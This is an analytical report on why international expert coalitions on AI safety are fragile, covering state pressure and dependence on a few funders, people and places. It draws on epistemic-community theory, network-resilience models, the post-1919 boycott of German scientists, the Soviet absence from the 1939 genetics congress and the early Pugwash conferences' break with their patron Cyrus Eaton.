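# The fragility of international expert cooperation on AI safety: state pressure and dependence on a few funders, people and places

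## What an expert coalition is and how it can fail

AI safety is the study and practice of keeping artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research for policymakers, defines a safe system as one that is unlikely to cause harm through malicious misuse or malfunction. A company can train a system in one country while the people who misuse it, and the people it hurts, live in others. A government that regulates only its own developers is therefore still exposed to risks from foreign ones. Governments at the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, declared many of these risks "inherently international in nature". Experts seek agreement across borders because the risks cross them, and because governments can hardly negotiate limits while their advisers disagree about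 what the systems can do.

Much of the contact between rival countries is already between researchers. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, found that China has been the largest foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017, although most American safety papers have no foreign author. When they wrote, the two governments had much less contact with each other than the researchers did.

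An expert coalition is a group of scientists or other specialists from several countries who work together over time to assess or reduce a risk. Such groups existed generations before AI, and governments and funders have repeatedly put them under strain.

### Four forms

A track-two dialogue brings together people from rival countries who attend as private persons but can reach their governments. A well-known example is Pugwash, the series of meetings where Soviet and American scientists discussed nuclear weapons. Track one, as NTI's *Risky Business* defines it, is direct communication between governments. USIP, the United States Institute of Peace, also recognises a track 1.5, in which officials take part unofficially alongside outside experts. The distinctions are not always clear in practice, and *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice* describes participants who range from people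 far removed from official life to officials "acting in their private capacity". Joseph Montville, whose definition a study group at Princeton University adopted, thought the purpose of such talks was to help leaders by exploring solutions without the need to bargain.

Private talks sometimes become official ones. The Oslo talks between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization began on track two (unofficial) and ended on track one (official), according to USIP. But poor official relations can also hinder unofficial talks. In *Talking to the Enemy*, Kaye compared dialogues in South Asia and the Middle East and found the South Asian ones somewhat more effective, partly because the lack of progress in official Arab-Israeli talks had hindered the unofficial ones.

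An assessment body reviews existing research for governments without making policy. The *International AI Safety Report* is one example. More than 100 experts worked on the 2026 edition, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. Its writers had full discretion over the content and made no specific policy recommendations.

In a network of government offices, officials deal directly with their counterparts abroad. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, points to Anne-Marie Slaughter's work on such networks among regulators, judges and legislators. In AI, the members are the state institutes that test advanced models. Bucknall and colleagues cite a joint testing exercise by the American and British institutes. Because the participants are civil servants, their own government can order them to stop taking part.

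Scientific conferences and unions are less directly concerned with risk. A conference brings together researchers who submit papers, and a union is a federation of national academies or learned societies. Neither requires its participants to agree about any danger, but both give people from rival countries a regular reason to meet, and the other forms of coalition recruit from them.

### Why governments listen to experts, and when they do not

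The standard account of how such groups gain influence comes from the political scientist Peter Haas. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some domain and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy there. Its members need not come from one discipline or be natural scientists. They do have to share four things:

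1. principled beliefs, meaning values that give them a reason to act;
2. causal beliefs about what produces the problem, from which they work out which policies would lead to which results;
3. notions of validity, meaning criteria internal to the group for weighing and accepting evidence;
4. a common policy enterprise, meaning a set of practices that they direct at the problem in the belief that human welfare will gain.

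The protection of the ozone layer, one of the cases in the special issue, illustrates the four elements. Atmospheric scientists thought the layer worth protecting, believed that chlorofluorocarbons destroyed it, agreed on how to test that claim, and worked for controls on the chemicals. Haas used the four elements to distinguish epistemic communities from professions and interest groups. Members of a profession such as economics share methods but not a cause, while an interest group keeps pressing its cause whatever the evidence. Haas argued that members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate if findings undermined their causal beliefs.

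Haas's explanation of their influence starts from uncertainty. Governments usually know, or think they know, what they want. On a new technical problem they may not, because they cannot trace how one action leads to another. A crisis makes this worse because routine procedures stop working and leaders cannot even tell which policy would help them keep power. They then turn to specialists, who can explain causes and likely results, show how problems connect, help a state work out its own interests, and draft policies. Some specialists move into ministries and international secretariats, where their ideas outlast the crisis. A government they have persuaded may go on to persuade others, so Haas expected a transnational community to have more lasting influence than a national one, though a national one can matter a good deal. In the same issue, Emanuel Adler credited arms control experts based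 in the United States with ideas that led to the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences.

Haas took seriously the objection that governments listen to experts only when it suits them. His contributors drew on two schools of thought, one of which presumes that leaders defer only to technical advice that serves ends they already have. He noted that a cynical government can use experts to justify a decision it has already taken, to put off acting until someone else is in office, or to have somebody to blame. He also accepted that the distribution of power among states strongly limits what experts achieve. John Ikenberry, who studied the economists behind the Anglo-American settlement after the Second World War, found that expert agreement mattered only in areas removed from day-to-day politics.

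Cross reports that other critics, David Toke and Ronald Krebs, thought the influence of these communities was overstated because ministers also listen to rival groups, and that Krebs suspected some members of merely reflecting the culture and strategic interests of their own countries. James Sebenius and Claire Dunlop argued that experts who want results end up bargaining like everyone else, and that they then no longer persuade others through their knowledge.

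Haas answered the cynical reading by arguing that experts whom a government calls in for political reasons sometimes move its policy towards goals it did not have at the outset. Showing this requires finding governments that changed course after hearing the experts and had no other reason to. His contributors tried to find them by comparing policymakers over time, and countries with active expert communities against countries without them. The method is reasonable, but it relies on only a handful of cases, and a determined sceptic can usually find some interest that the new policy served.

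Haas argues that governments listen to experts while they are unsure of their own interests, whereas sceptics argue that they listen while the advice is convenient. On both accounts, governments can stop listening even if the quality of the science hasn't changed, so the dispute matters less than it seems to for the fragility of coalitions.

AI safety fits the four elements unevenly. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises an ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues (2024), who concluded that the part of the field rooted in effective altruism, a movement for doing the most good with given resources, had formed an epistemic community. They found it close-knit, heavily reliant on trust and reputation, and at risk of intellectual monoculture. Agreement is weaker across borders. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) relays the observation that there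 is no international consensus on AI risks comparable to the unified response to the bombing of Hiroshima.

AI researchers have particular difficulty agreeing on tests of validity. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, recall that inspectors under the treaty on intermediate-range missiles measured neutrons to tell a banned missile from a permitted one that looked identical, and both sides could accept the reading. AI researchers have no comparable instrument, and methods for inspecting the inner workings of a model do not yet produce evidence that experts everywhere would accept.

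### How governments apply pressure

State pressure is any act by which a government changes who can take part in an expert coalition, what it may say, or whether it has money. The methods differ in how much they burden the government and how visible they are.

- Visa and travel bans. A host country refuses entry to foreign experts, or a government keeps its own experts at home. The meeting goes ahead with empty chairs.
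- Exclusion of a nationality. Governments, or organisers acting under their influence, bar everyone from a given country whatever their individual views.
- Withdrawal of money or membership. A state stops paying, leaves, or does both. The remaining members must then cover the gap or shrink the programme.
- Sanctions law. A government forbids dealings with listed persons and institutions. Bucknall and colleagues note that academics may have to check foreign partners against sanctions lists and consult lists of export-controlled goods. An organiser who is unsure how far the law reaches has a reason to turn away more people than it requires.
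- Control of nominations. Where governments choose the members, they can send loyal ones, or none.
- Changes of mandate. The body keeps its staff and budget, but its sponsors narrow the questions it may study or take away its permission to publish.

Governments that do these things may have security reasons. Bucknall and colleagues set out the security case against cooperation with a rival. They noted that some safety techniques also make models more capable, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Joint tests of whether a model could help someone build a biological or nuclear weapon may expose secrets, and a partner could plant a hidden weakness in shared software. They judged that the danger varies with the subject, and that shared protocols and methods for verifying agreements were among the safer areas for joint work.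 On that view, a blanket ban on contact is hard to justify, though a ban on some kinds of joint testing is easier to defend.

### What a hub does for a coalition

How much damage state pressure does to a coalition depends partly on hub concentration, the coalition's dependence on one or a few suppliers of something it needs. Four kinds matter most. A coalition can depend on a funder for money, or on particular people, such as an organiser whom both sides trust. It can depend on a place, usually a city where the members live or meet. It also depends on its legal seat, the country whose law binds the organisation that runs it, wherever its members live.

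One coalition can combine several of these. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* records that the British government commissioned the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*. The report's secretariat is split between Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Montreal, and the British Crown owns the copyright. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who chairs the report, is ultimately responsible for the text.

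Founders have good reasons to build a coalition around a hub. Connecting everyone in a group of ten to everyone else takes 45 acquaintances, while an organiser who knows the other nine needs only those nine. One funder can also decide in a week what a committee of twelve governments would discuss for a year. Most importantly, a hub can vouch for strangers. A Chinese and an American scientist who have no grounds for trusting each other may both trust the person who invited them, which matters a great deal in a field that depends on reputation. A hub may also help a coalition persuade governments, since Cross expects experts who know each other well and speak with one voice to do so more often than a scattered group would. But relying on a hub also gives an opponent a place to apply pressure.

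Two networks of ten people illustrate the trade-off. In a star, one hub is linked to each of the nine other members, who have no links to each other. In a ring, each person is linked to two neighbours. After people leave, two remaining members count as connected if a message can pass between them, directly or through others who remain.

| | Star of ten | Ring of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Links to maintain | 9 | 10 |
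| Average steps between two people | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| Connected pairs after losing an ordinary member (of 36) | 36 | 36 |
| Connected pairs after losing the hub (of 36) | 0 | no hub to lose |
| Average connected pairs after two random losses (of 28) | 22.4 | 18.7 |
| Connected pairs after the two most damaging losses (of 28) | 0 | 12 |

If an ordinary member of the star drops out, the other nine people remain in touch, but if the hub drops out, no two of the remaining nine can reach each other. The ring survives any single loss, though messages then have to travel further. After two random losses, the star does better on average, because there is a four-in-five chance that the hub is not among the people lost, whereas the ring breaks in two unless those people were neighbours. The star therefore copes well with random losses but poorly with an opponent who chooses whom to remove.

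In 2000, the physicists Albert, Jeong and Barabási showed that the same contrast holds in much larger networks. Their paper, *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, compared two computer-generated networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In one, links were placed at random, so most nodes had about the same number. In the other, new nodes were more likely to link to nodes that already had many links. The probability of linking to node *i* was *k*ᵢ / Σⱼ*k*ⱼ, where *k*ᵢ is the number of links that node *i* already had. This produces a scale-free network, in which most nodes have very few links and a few have very many. A community probably grows in a similar way if newcomers seek introductions to its best-connected members.

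They then deleted nodes and measured the average shortest path between those that remained. In the scale-free network, deleting 5% of the nodes at random made no difference, but deleting the 5% with the most links doubled the average path. Once they had deleted about 18% in that order, the network broke into small fragments. The evenly linked network broke up at about 28%, whether they chose nodes at random or by number of links. The gap between random and targeted deletion was wider on a map of the Internet with 6,209 nodes, where deleting a random 2.5% had no effect and deleting the best-connected 2.5% more than tripled the average path.

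These numbers do not carry over to a group of scientists. In the model, no new links form after a loss, but people can make new ones. Two members who met through an organiser can write to each other after the organiser has gone, and another foundation may take over a grant. This report calls replacing a lost funder, member or host so that the work continues "substitution". A diagram of the links does not show whether substitution will happen in time. The model also leaves out ways in which one loss can cause others, such as when a ban on one participant frightens off ten more. Finally, the model's nodes are interchangeable, but the members of a coalition between rivals are not. If Beijing keeps all the Chinese members of a Chinese-American dialogue at home, the dialogue ends even though the Americans are all still in contact with each other.

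### Measuring concentration and comparing cases

For money, at least, concentration has a simple measure. The Herfindahl index is the sum of the squared shares of a total:

H = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

where *s*₁ is the share of the largest supplier, *s*₂ that of the next, and so on. If two funders each pay half of a coalition's budget, H is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. If one pays 90% and the other 10%, H is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. A single funder gives 1, and a hundred equal ones give 0.01. Dividing 1 by H turns the index into an equivalent number of equal funders: two in the even case, about 1.2 in the lopsided one, which is a fair description of a coalition whose second funder could not keep it alive alone.

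The index has limitations that matter in a field like AI safety research, where a few donors supply much of the money. It counts two foundations as separate even if both fortunes depend on the same company's shares, or if one government could freeze both accounts. A high value also doesn't show that a loss would be fatal, because a replacement may be available.

A coalition under pressure has three possible outcomes. It survives if it keeps the members it needs, its task and its independence, whether or not it replaces what it loses. It survives in name only if it still exists but has lost one of those things. It collapses if it stops working. The second outcome takes the most judgement to identify, because someone has to decide which members the coalition needs. A useful test is whether the coalition could still do what its founders set it up to do. For example, a climate panel can continue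 its work after losing a small country's delegate, but an arms dialogue between two sides can't continue if either side leaves.

The same five questions apply to every case, from the scientific unions of 1919 to the United Nations panel on AI. Who convened the coalition? Who paid for it? Where was it legally based, and where did it actually work? Which state put pressure on it, and how? What happened next?

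The answers need some caution, because collapse looks rarer than it was when the groups that lasted leave the most records. A lasting body has a secretariat, an archive and in time an official history, while a group that broke up after two meetings may leave a few letters, and one that a government frightened out of forming leaves nothing.

The other difficulty is the small number of cases. Four kinds of hub and six means of pressure make 24 combinations, which is more than the number of well-documented coalitions. The causes also tend to occur together. For example, a government that stops paying has often quarrelled with the other members. A comparison of so few cases cannot separate the effect of losing a funder from the effect of the quarrel. It can still disprove a general claim, since a single coalition that kept working after losing its largest funder shows that such a loss is not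 always fatal. The order of events within a case helps too, because a loss of funding cannot have driven members away if they stopped coming before it happened.

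## Scientists excluded and kept at home, 1919 to 1940

Historians have described two failures of scientific cooperation between the world wars. In the first, scientists from the victorious powers shut out those from the defeated ones. In the second, the Soviet government kept its geneticists away from a congress that one of them was supposed to lead.

### The boycott of German science

Several German academies started the International Association of Academies in 1899, and on the eve of the First World War it had 19 member academies in 14 countries. In 1914 a group of German scholars issued a manifesto, "To the Civilized World!", denying German war guilt and war crimes. *The boycott against German scientists and the German language* traces the later boycott to this manifesto. Fauque (2019), in *Reorganizing chemistry after World War I*, also points to the destruction of the university library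 at Leuven, the massacre of Belgian civilians and the first use of gas in April 1915. She writes that for several years after the war, Allied scientists could not conceive of sitting at the same table as Germans.

The plan for a new organisation came from officers of the Allied academies. At the end of 1916 Gaston Darboux, a permanent secretary of the Académie des sciences in Paris, wrote to the physicist Arthur Schuster, secretary of the Royal Society in London, to suggest a meeting about how to organise science after the war. Darboux died within weeks, and his successor, the mathematician Émile Picard, took up the idea in 1917 with Schuster and the American astronomer George Ellery Hale. Hale proposed an international body made up of national research councils. The exclusion came from the French academy, whose members resolved on 30 September 1918 that the enemy states should have no place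 in any international scientific association.

Nine days later, 33 delegates from eight Allied countries met in London, and their decisions drew heavily on the French text. A second conference, in Paris that November, created the International Research Council and elected Picard as its president. In July 1919 an assembly in Brussels approved the statutes, which the founders intended to leave unchanged for twelve years. The council was to control international relations in science through a union for each discipline. Only countries that belonged to the council could join a union.

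Scientists wrote the exclusion themselves, and the academy in Paris voted for it six weeks before the armistice. The council's first executive committee consisted entirely of mathematicians, astronomers and physicists. National academies may well be so close to their governments that no minister needed to order what the academicians were already volunteering to do. If so, experts can exclude a whole nationality without any act of state, out of loyalty and anger they share with their countrymen. The question of whether a government or the organisers are doing the excluding arises again in the 2026 dispute over sanctions at NeurIPS, a large AI conference.

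Fox writes in *The International Research Council and Its Unions, 1919-1931* that the membership ban also kept scientists from Germany, Austria, Bulgaria and what remained of the Ottoman Empire out of congresses, and that the founders meant to forbid even the use of German. The new organisations adopted French and English as their only official languages. *The boycott against German scientists and the German language* links this to a lasting decline of German as a language of science, although the flight of scientists from Germany after 1933 must also have contributed.

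Chemists had set up the International Association of Chemical Societies in 1911, and it had 14 member societies and an endowment meant to last 29 years. The money came from one man, the Belgian industrialist Ernest Solvay, on condition that the association's secretary worked in Brussels and that it met there every other year. In 1919 its president, Albin Haller, had to propose dissolving the association he had founded. Eleven societies replied, and seven of them, half the membership, agreed to dissolve it, form a successor without the Central Powers and return Solvay's money. Solvay had been willing to fund an Allied successor if it kept its headquarters in Brussels, but a rival group of French and British chemists had already drafted statutes for a body based in Paris, which became the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC).

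The new union quickly replaced the chemists' old association and took over most of its programme, including the naming of compounds and the table of atomic weights. The chemists also hoped to launch a bibliographical periodical independent of the German ones, which would have duplicated work that German chemists were already doing.

Opposition to the ban grew once the council admitted countries that had been neutral in the war. Its founders had at first rejected the neutral countries too, as one of their "questions of principle", according to Fauque's (2019) slides for the centenary of the first unions. The Netherlands joined with misgivings, because Dutch scientists had long-standing ties with colleagues in Germany and Austria. Ernst Cohen, a chemist from Utrecht, worked to relax the ban while he was president of IUPAC from 1925 to 1928.

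Some of the victors were also changing their minds. By 1923 William Albert Noyes, a leading figure in the American Chemical Society, thought it was time to admit the Germans, and Fox believes that many Americans agreed with him. At the mathematicians' congress in Toronto in 1924, the American delegation appealed for an end to the exclusions. The Italian, Danish, Dutch, Swedish, Norwegian and British delegations seconded the appeal, according to the University of Seville's *Mathematics knows no other homeland than the realm of culture*. Mapping Ignorance's *International scientific institutions between war and peace* reports that French and Belgian representatives resisted this longest.

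The rule changed only after the Locarno agreements of 1925 had opened the way to reconciliation between France and Germany and to German membership of the League of Nations. In the summer of 1926 the council called a special assembly, which made any member of the League eligible to join. Scientists had been objecting for at least three years by then, so their objections were probably not enough on their own. The new rule also let governments decide who was acceptable, since a country's scientists could now qualify through its membership of the League.

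Germany did not join, even though the council sent its academies a special invitation. Some German scientists and institutions had begun their own boycott, which hindered renewed cooperation. German scientists also had less and less to gain from membership, since they regularly attended congresses in the later 1920s despite their irregular status. The mathematicians at Bologna in 1928 and the chemists at Liège in 1930 gave the German delegation a standing ovation. The chemists also elected Fritz Haber, the pioneer of gas warfare, as a vice-president of IUPAC, although the use of gas fifteen years earlier had been one of the reasons for excluding the Germans.

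By July 1930 the unions were ignoring the International Research Council on membership, the matter it had cared about most. That month the council began the procedure that replaced it a year later with the International Council of Scientific Unions, a federation in which each discipline ran its own affairs. The old council had bound all its unions, eight by 1931, to a single membership rule, which a few determined delegates could defend for years. After 1931 a quarrel over members in one union no longer had to spread to the others. The unions survived the old council's collapse, and the federation continues today as part of the International Science Council.

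### The genetics congress, from Moscow to Edinburgh

Geneticists were organised differently. They had met irregularly since 1899, and in Paris in 1911 both the Americans and the Germans offered to host the next congress. According to *International Science Between the World Wars*, the delegates settled the matter by electing a permanent committee, with members from nine countries, to choose the time and place of future meetings. A later version of this committee saved the seventh congress.

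Nikolai Vavilov, a Soviet botanist and geneticist, had collected seeds in about 50 countries and headed the two main Soviet institutes in his field. Krementsov (1996), in *A "Second Front" in Soviet Genetics*, names Vavilov, Theodosius Dobzhansky and Nikolai Timofeev-Ressovsky as the three people who did most to build lasting ties with Western geneticists. Only Vavilov still worked in the Soviet Union, as Dobzhansky had settled in the United States and Timofeev-Ressovsky in Germany. Vavilov was also the only Soviet geneticist at the Sixth International Congress of Genetics, in Ithaca, New York, in 1932, where the delegates elected him president of the seventh.

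Nikolai Vavilov wanted to hold the International Congress of Genetics in Moscow, and he asked Hermann Muller, an American geneticist who worked at his institute from 1933 to 1937, to help. According to Indiana University Libraries' *Hermann J. Muller*, Soviet scientists were eager to show off their progress. The authorities approved the geneticists' request to host the congress in 1937.

Vavilov's position at home was already weakening. Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who denied that genes exist, promised new crop varieties in two or three years when geneticists needed four or five, and this appealed to Stalin after the famine of 1932–1933. *Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019) records that Vavilov lost the presidency of the Lenin Academy of Agricultural Sciences in 1935 and that Lysenko became its president in 1938. It also records that the secret police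 shot 12 of the academy's 52 full members on false charges between 1936 and 1938.

The organisers of the Moscow congress ran into trouble with Lysenko's followers and with political control over science. At the end of 1936 the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, cancelled the congress it had approved. A few months later the geneticists persuaded it to reconsider, and it offered to hold the congress in 1938. But the decision now rested with the permanent committee under the Norwegian geneticist Otto Mohr, which moved the congress to Edinburgh for August 1939. The University of Edinburgh's *The Lysenko Controversy* attributes the move to endless delays in planning. F. A. E. Crew, director of the university's Institute of Animal Genetics, took over as organiser.

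Moving the congress from Moscow to Edinburgh meant that every Soviet geneticist needed permission to travel abroad to attend. The committee had good reason to distrust the offer to hold it in Moscow in 1938, since the Politburo had already broken its word once and the purge was at its height. But the move gave the Soviet government a simple way to keep its own scientists from attending.

The new organisers nominated Vavilov as president again and invited about 50 Soviet geneticists, but the Soviet government let none of them go. Krementsov dates Vavilov's message of withdrawal to a few days before the opening, but Crow, in the journal *Genetics*, writes that the Soviets withdrew a month before it and that the congress lost 50 papers as a result. At the opening ceremony the organisers left an empty chair on the platform for Vavilov.

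Nikolai Koltsov was one of the missing speakers. In 1927 he had proposed that each chromosome contains a single giant molecule made of two mirror-image strands, each able to rebuild the other after a cell divides. According to Soyfer's Russian-language book *Stalin and the Swindlers in Science* (2014), Koltsov was to present this idea in Edinburgh. He died in 1940. James Watson and Francis Crick did not cite him when they proposed their double helix in 1953.

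The Edinburgh congress went ahead, but war was days away and the organisers closed it early. TIME's 1939 report *When Gene Meets Gene* put the membership at 500. Delegations left before the end, and those present read out the papers of absent authors. Some delegates sailed home on the liner *Athenia*, which a German submarine sank hours after Britain declared war. An American geneticist and his wife were among those killed. Still, the published proceedings, which Cain digitised in *Using LLMs to Query 1939 International Genetical Congress*, list 331 papers and abstracts. Muller also drafted a statement against racist eugenics, and 22 other geneticists signed it. He sent a copy to Vavilov, whose reply was the last letter between them.

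Historians disagree about why the Soviet government kept its delegation at home. Indiana University Libraries attribute the ban to the politics of genetics, as Western geneticists tended to at the time. Krementsov thinks those geneticists were mistaken and that the government was cutting foreign contacts of every kind. He cites the records of the one Soviet agency that handled scientific correspondence with Americans. Its file from June 1936 to December 1940 is 130 pages long. In 1943, when Moscow wanted Western help against Germany, the agency's scientific correspondence ran to several thousand pages, although Lysenko was still in favour. Both explanations can be partly true, since isolation helped Lysenko, who dismissed Western genetics as foreign. But if Krementsov is right about the main cause, no concession by the congress organisers would have brought the Soviet delegation to Edinburgh.

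In June 1939, two months before the congress, Lysenko and his ally Isai Prezent complained to the head of the Soviet government, Viacheslav Molotov, that Vavilov was making it look as though the country persecuted science. Borinskaya and colleagues believe this complaint led to Vavilov's arrest. The police seized him at Chernovtsy, in western Ukraine, on 6 August 1940, and he died of starvation in prison at Saratov on 26 January 1943. Lysenko took over Vavilov's Institute of Genetics. Levina (1995) gives the dates of Vavilov's arrest and death in *Vavilov, Lysenko, Timofeev-Resovsky*.

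The Moscow Times' *Unnatural Selection* claims that Stalin delayed Vavilov's arrest because he feared the reaction of Vavilov's admirers abroad, and that the outbreak of war removed this obstacle. The fourteen months between the complaint and the arrest fit that account but don't prove it. If it is correct, foreign colleagues gave Vavilov some protection while Stalin cared what they thought, and moving a congress could not prolong it.

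The genetics congress met again in Stockholm in July 1948, with Muller as president. A few weeks later Lysenko, with Stalin's approval, had a session of the agricultural academy in Moscow condemn genetics as a false science. Soviet schools and universities did not teach genetics again until after 1964.

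## Soviet and American scientists in Pugwash and after, 1955 to 1987

The Soviet government, which had kept its geneticists away from Edinburgh in 1939, let four scientists travel to Pugwash, Nova Scotia, in July 1957 to discuss nuclear weapons with Americans and others at a businessman's lodge. That meeting began the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, which organisers of later talks between Chinese and Western AI scientists have taken as a model.

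### From the manifesto to the lodge

On 9 July 1955, in London, the philosopher Bertrand Russell read out a statement now known as the Russell-Einstein Manifesto. Written in response to the hydrogen bomb, it called for an end to nuclear tests and for scientists to meet and discuss the danger. Kraft and Sachse (2020), in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, count eleven scientists among the signatories, nine of them Nobel laureates. Only one, the Polish physicist Leopold Infeld, came from the communist bloc.

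Russell's group had no money for a conference. Within days Cyrus Eaton, a Nova Scotian who had made a fortune in Cleveland from coal, steel and railways, offered to pay for one if the scientists met at his lodge in Pugwash. The Greek shipowner Aristotle Onassis made a similar offer for a meeting in Monte Carlo. The organisers disliked both conditions and planned instead to meet in New Delhi in January 1957, an idea Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru welcomed. Then the Suez crisis made travel uncertain, and they went back to Eaton. According to *Patronage Impossible* (Sachse, 2020), Russell and the physicist Joseph Rotblat insisted on keeping the conference strictly separate from everything else Eaton did.

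By the official count, 22 scientists from ten countries attended. That December a Continuing Committee of five met in London to plan further conferences. In 1958 it grew to nine members, three each from the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. Rotblat did most of the organising from London, while the conferences moved from country to country.

The committee wanted to influence governments, open a channel between scientists and educate the public. Eugene Rabinowitch, an American biophysicist who edited the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, soon saw that these aims conflicted. In 1959 he wrote to Rotblat that they could appeal to the public without caring whether anyone thought them respectable, but they needed the trust of the "establishments" to carry messages between governments. Rabinowitch thought carrying messages was much more important, and Eaton was making it harder.

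### One patron

Eaton paid for the three early conferences in Canada, at Pugwash in 1957, Lac Beauport in March 1958 and Pugwash again in August 1959. For the third conference, at Kitzbühel and Vienna in September 1958, the physicist Hans Thirring helped secure Austrian public money, but the Americans still had to raise the money for their own fares. About a dozen donors gave them a total of $24,000, including $10,000 from Eaton.

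The first two conferences score 1 on the Herfindahl index, meaning each had a single funder. The American travel fund for Vienna scores roughly 0.2 to 0.3, depending on how the other donors split the remaining $14,000, equivalent to about four or five equal funders. By that measure, the scientists became much more independent in six months.

The measure does not count the work of Eaton's office staff. Betty Royon, his personal assistant, and her secretaries typed papers at the last minute and worked through the night so that participants had a record of each day's talks the next morning. At Lac Beauport they processed nearly 1,000 pages. They also compiled the proceedings and posted them to heads of government. The committee held its fourth conference at Baden, near Vienna, in the summer of 1959 without Eaton's money or staff. Rotblat thought it less effective than the earlier ones, probably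 for lack of proper organisation. The scientists returned to Eaton's lodge within weeks.

Eaton wanted the conferences held in his village and a seat at nearly all of them. He did not ask to set the agenda, but he wanted the scientists to share his politics. In 1959 he urged the committee to endorse a Soviet call for universal disarmament at once. Rabinowitch answered that the conferences could bring all scientists together only if they avoided statements that seemed to favour one side.

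Eaton kept making political gestures in public. On American television in May 1958 he compared the FBI's surveillance unfavourably with the Gestapo's. That September he published an article on the front page of *Pravda*, travelled straight from Moscow to the Kitzbühel conference, and insisted on giving one of the closing speeches in Vienna. In May 1960, a day after publicly insulting President Eisenhower at the end of the failed Paris summit, Nikita Khrushchev held his plane at Orly to chat with Eaton and his wife in front of the cameras. Six weeks later Eaton accepted the Lenin Peace Prize in the village of Pugwash.

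Eaton also held his own retreats at the lodge, on subjects from the Middle East to the liberal arts, and newspapers called those Pugwash conferences too. American readers could easily conclude that the physicists worked for him. This confusion made it harder for the scientists to raise money elsewhere. Early in 1960 the Ford Foundation declined to support them, partly because it found Pugwash too political and partly because it believed Eaton was already paying. A dominant patron's fame can therefore discourage other funders and make a coalition more dependent on him.

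### The break, and two accounts of it

The Continuing Committee discussed Eaton for much of a three-day meeting in June 1960. The American members wanted more distance from him. The Soviet members, the chemist Aleksandr Topchiev and the physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn, thought their colleagues were exaggerating, and Topchiev pointed out that without Eaton there would have been no meetings. All of them feared his influence with the press if they offended him. They agreed to limit his role quietly and to relieve Royon of her duties. Vladimir Pavlichenko, the Soviet members' interpreter, replaced her for the coming Moscow conference. Sachse identifies him as a KGB man.

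The quiet approach lasted until 13 September, when a news agency quoted Eaton as saying that "his Pugwash Scientists Conference" would meet in Moscow because the State Department would not admit Chinese physicists. The three American committee members, Rabinowitch, Harrison Brown and Bentley Glass, replied in an open letter that Eaton had not started the conferences or chosen their topics, that he would no longer fund them, and that he could attend only as a guest. They explained that the conference would be in Moscow because Soviet colleagues had offered the venue after five conferences in the West. The Americans also wanted to drop the name Pugwash, but the Soviet members resisted and it stayed.

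No single patron replaced Eaton. National groups increasingly paid their own members' costs, and the group that hosted a conference raised the money for it at home. Soviet hosts took on the Moscow conference of November 1960, and the British government backed the two conferences held in England in 1962. The meetings continued and grew under this arrangement. But Pugwash had replaced a private patron whom its members could dismiss with hosts who depended on their governments' goodwill, and the Soviet host was itself an arm of the state.

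Sachse explains the break mainly by the Americans' fear of anti-communism at home, which was strongest during a presidential campaign. Research in Eaton's papers in Cleveland supports giving him more credit. He had announced his plan for a meeting place for thinkers in December 1954, seven months before the manifesto, and had hosted Soviet and Chinese guests there in 1956. The conferences closely followed the format of his earlier retreats, with closed sessions broken up by meals, walks and boat trips, which admirers later called the Pugwash method. On this account, he and the scientists were competing over the purpose of the conferences. He wanted to include humanists and businessmen and to call openly for peace, while the scientists wanted an event for scientists that made few and careful statements.

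After the scientists prevailed over Eaton, the committee resolved in June 1960 to correct the impression that he was the founder by producing a "true history of Pugwash". Rotblat's official account, published in 1962, traced the conferences to the atomic scientists' campaigns of the 1940s and treated Eaton as one possible funder among several. The figure of 22 participants also partly reflects this concern for appearances, because a 23rd scientist, the left-wing Australian physicist Eric Burhop, attended but agreed to stay off the list.

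The two accounts are compatible on most points. Sachse notes that Rotblat's description of the Vienna meeting mentions Eaton as a guest but omits his closing speech. A coalition that no longer needs a patron has reasons to play down how much it once needed him, so official histories are poor evidence of how much a group depended on its funders.

### Pressure from Moscow and Washington

Soviet scientists attended only if their political leaders permitted it, and sometimes because those leaders asked them to. Pavlichenko's constant presence at committee meetings affected what they could say, although a Soviet member might speak more freely to a trusted Western colleague on a walk. In 1959 Royon's office sent 35,000 scientists a questionnaire about the future of the conferences. In the Soviet Union, where the Academy of Sciences ran the survey, 83% replied, and an overwhelming majority favoured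 large open meetings to influence public opinion, which their government also wanted from Pugwash. In Western countries only 20% replied, and most of those preferred small groups working on specific problems. Such wide agreement among the Soviet replies suggests that Soviet members had little room to differ from official policy.

Pressure in the United States kept scientists away even without a travel ban. The committee had planned the Moscow conference for April 1960 but postponed it because too few suitable Americans would come. It then chose September, but several Americans withdrew over the summer. Jerome Wiesner, an MIT professor who was likely to become science adviser if John F. Kennedy won the election, told Topchiev that American scientists did not dare go to Moscow during the campaign in case their opponents attacked them at home. The committee postponed the conference again, until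 after the election.

The same fear led members to exclude one of their own, the chemist and peace campaigner Linus Pauling. He was in trouble with a Senate subcommittee for refusing to name people who had helped him with a petition. At the committee's meeting in September 1960, Wiesner worried that Pauling would attract bad publicity. Without instructions from any official, the members concluded that he had better stay away from Moscow and that it would be unwise to send him the message of support Topchiev had asked for.

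In May 1961 the Senate's Internal Security Subcommittee published a study that claimed communists had exploited the conferences. It devoted twelve pages to Eaton and gave Russell the next most attention. Two years earlier, the study might have ended American participation. But by 1961 Wiesner was in the White House, other Kennedy advisers were attending, and the administration had a use for the channel.

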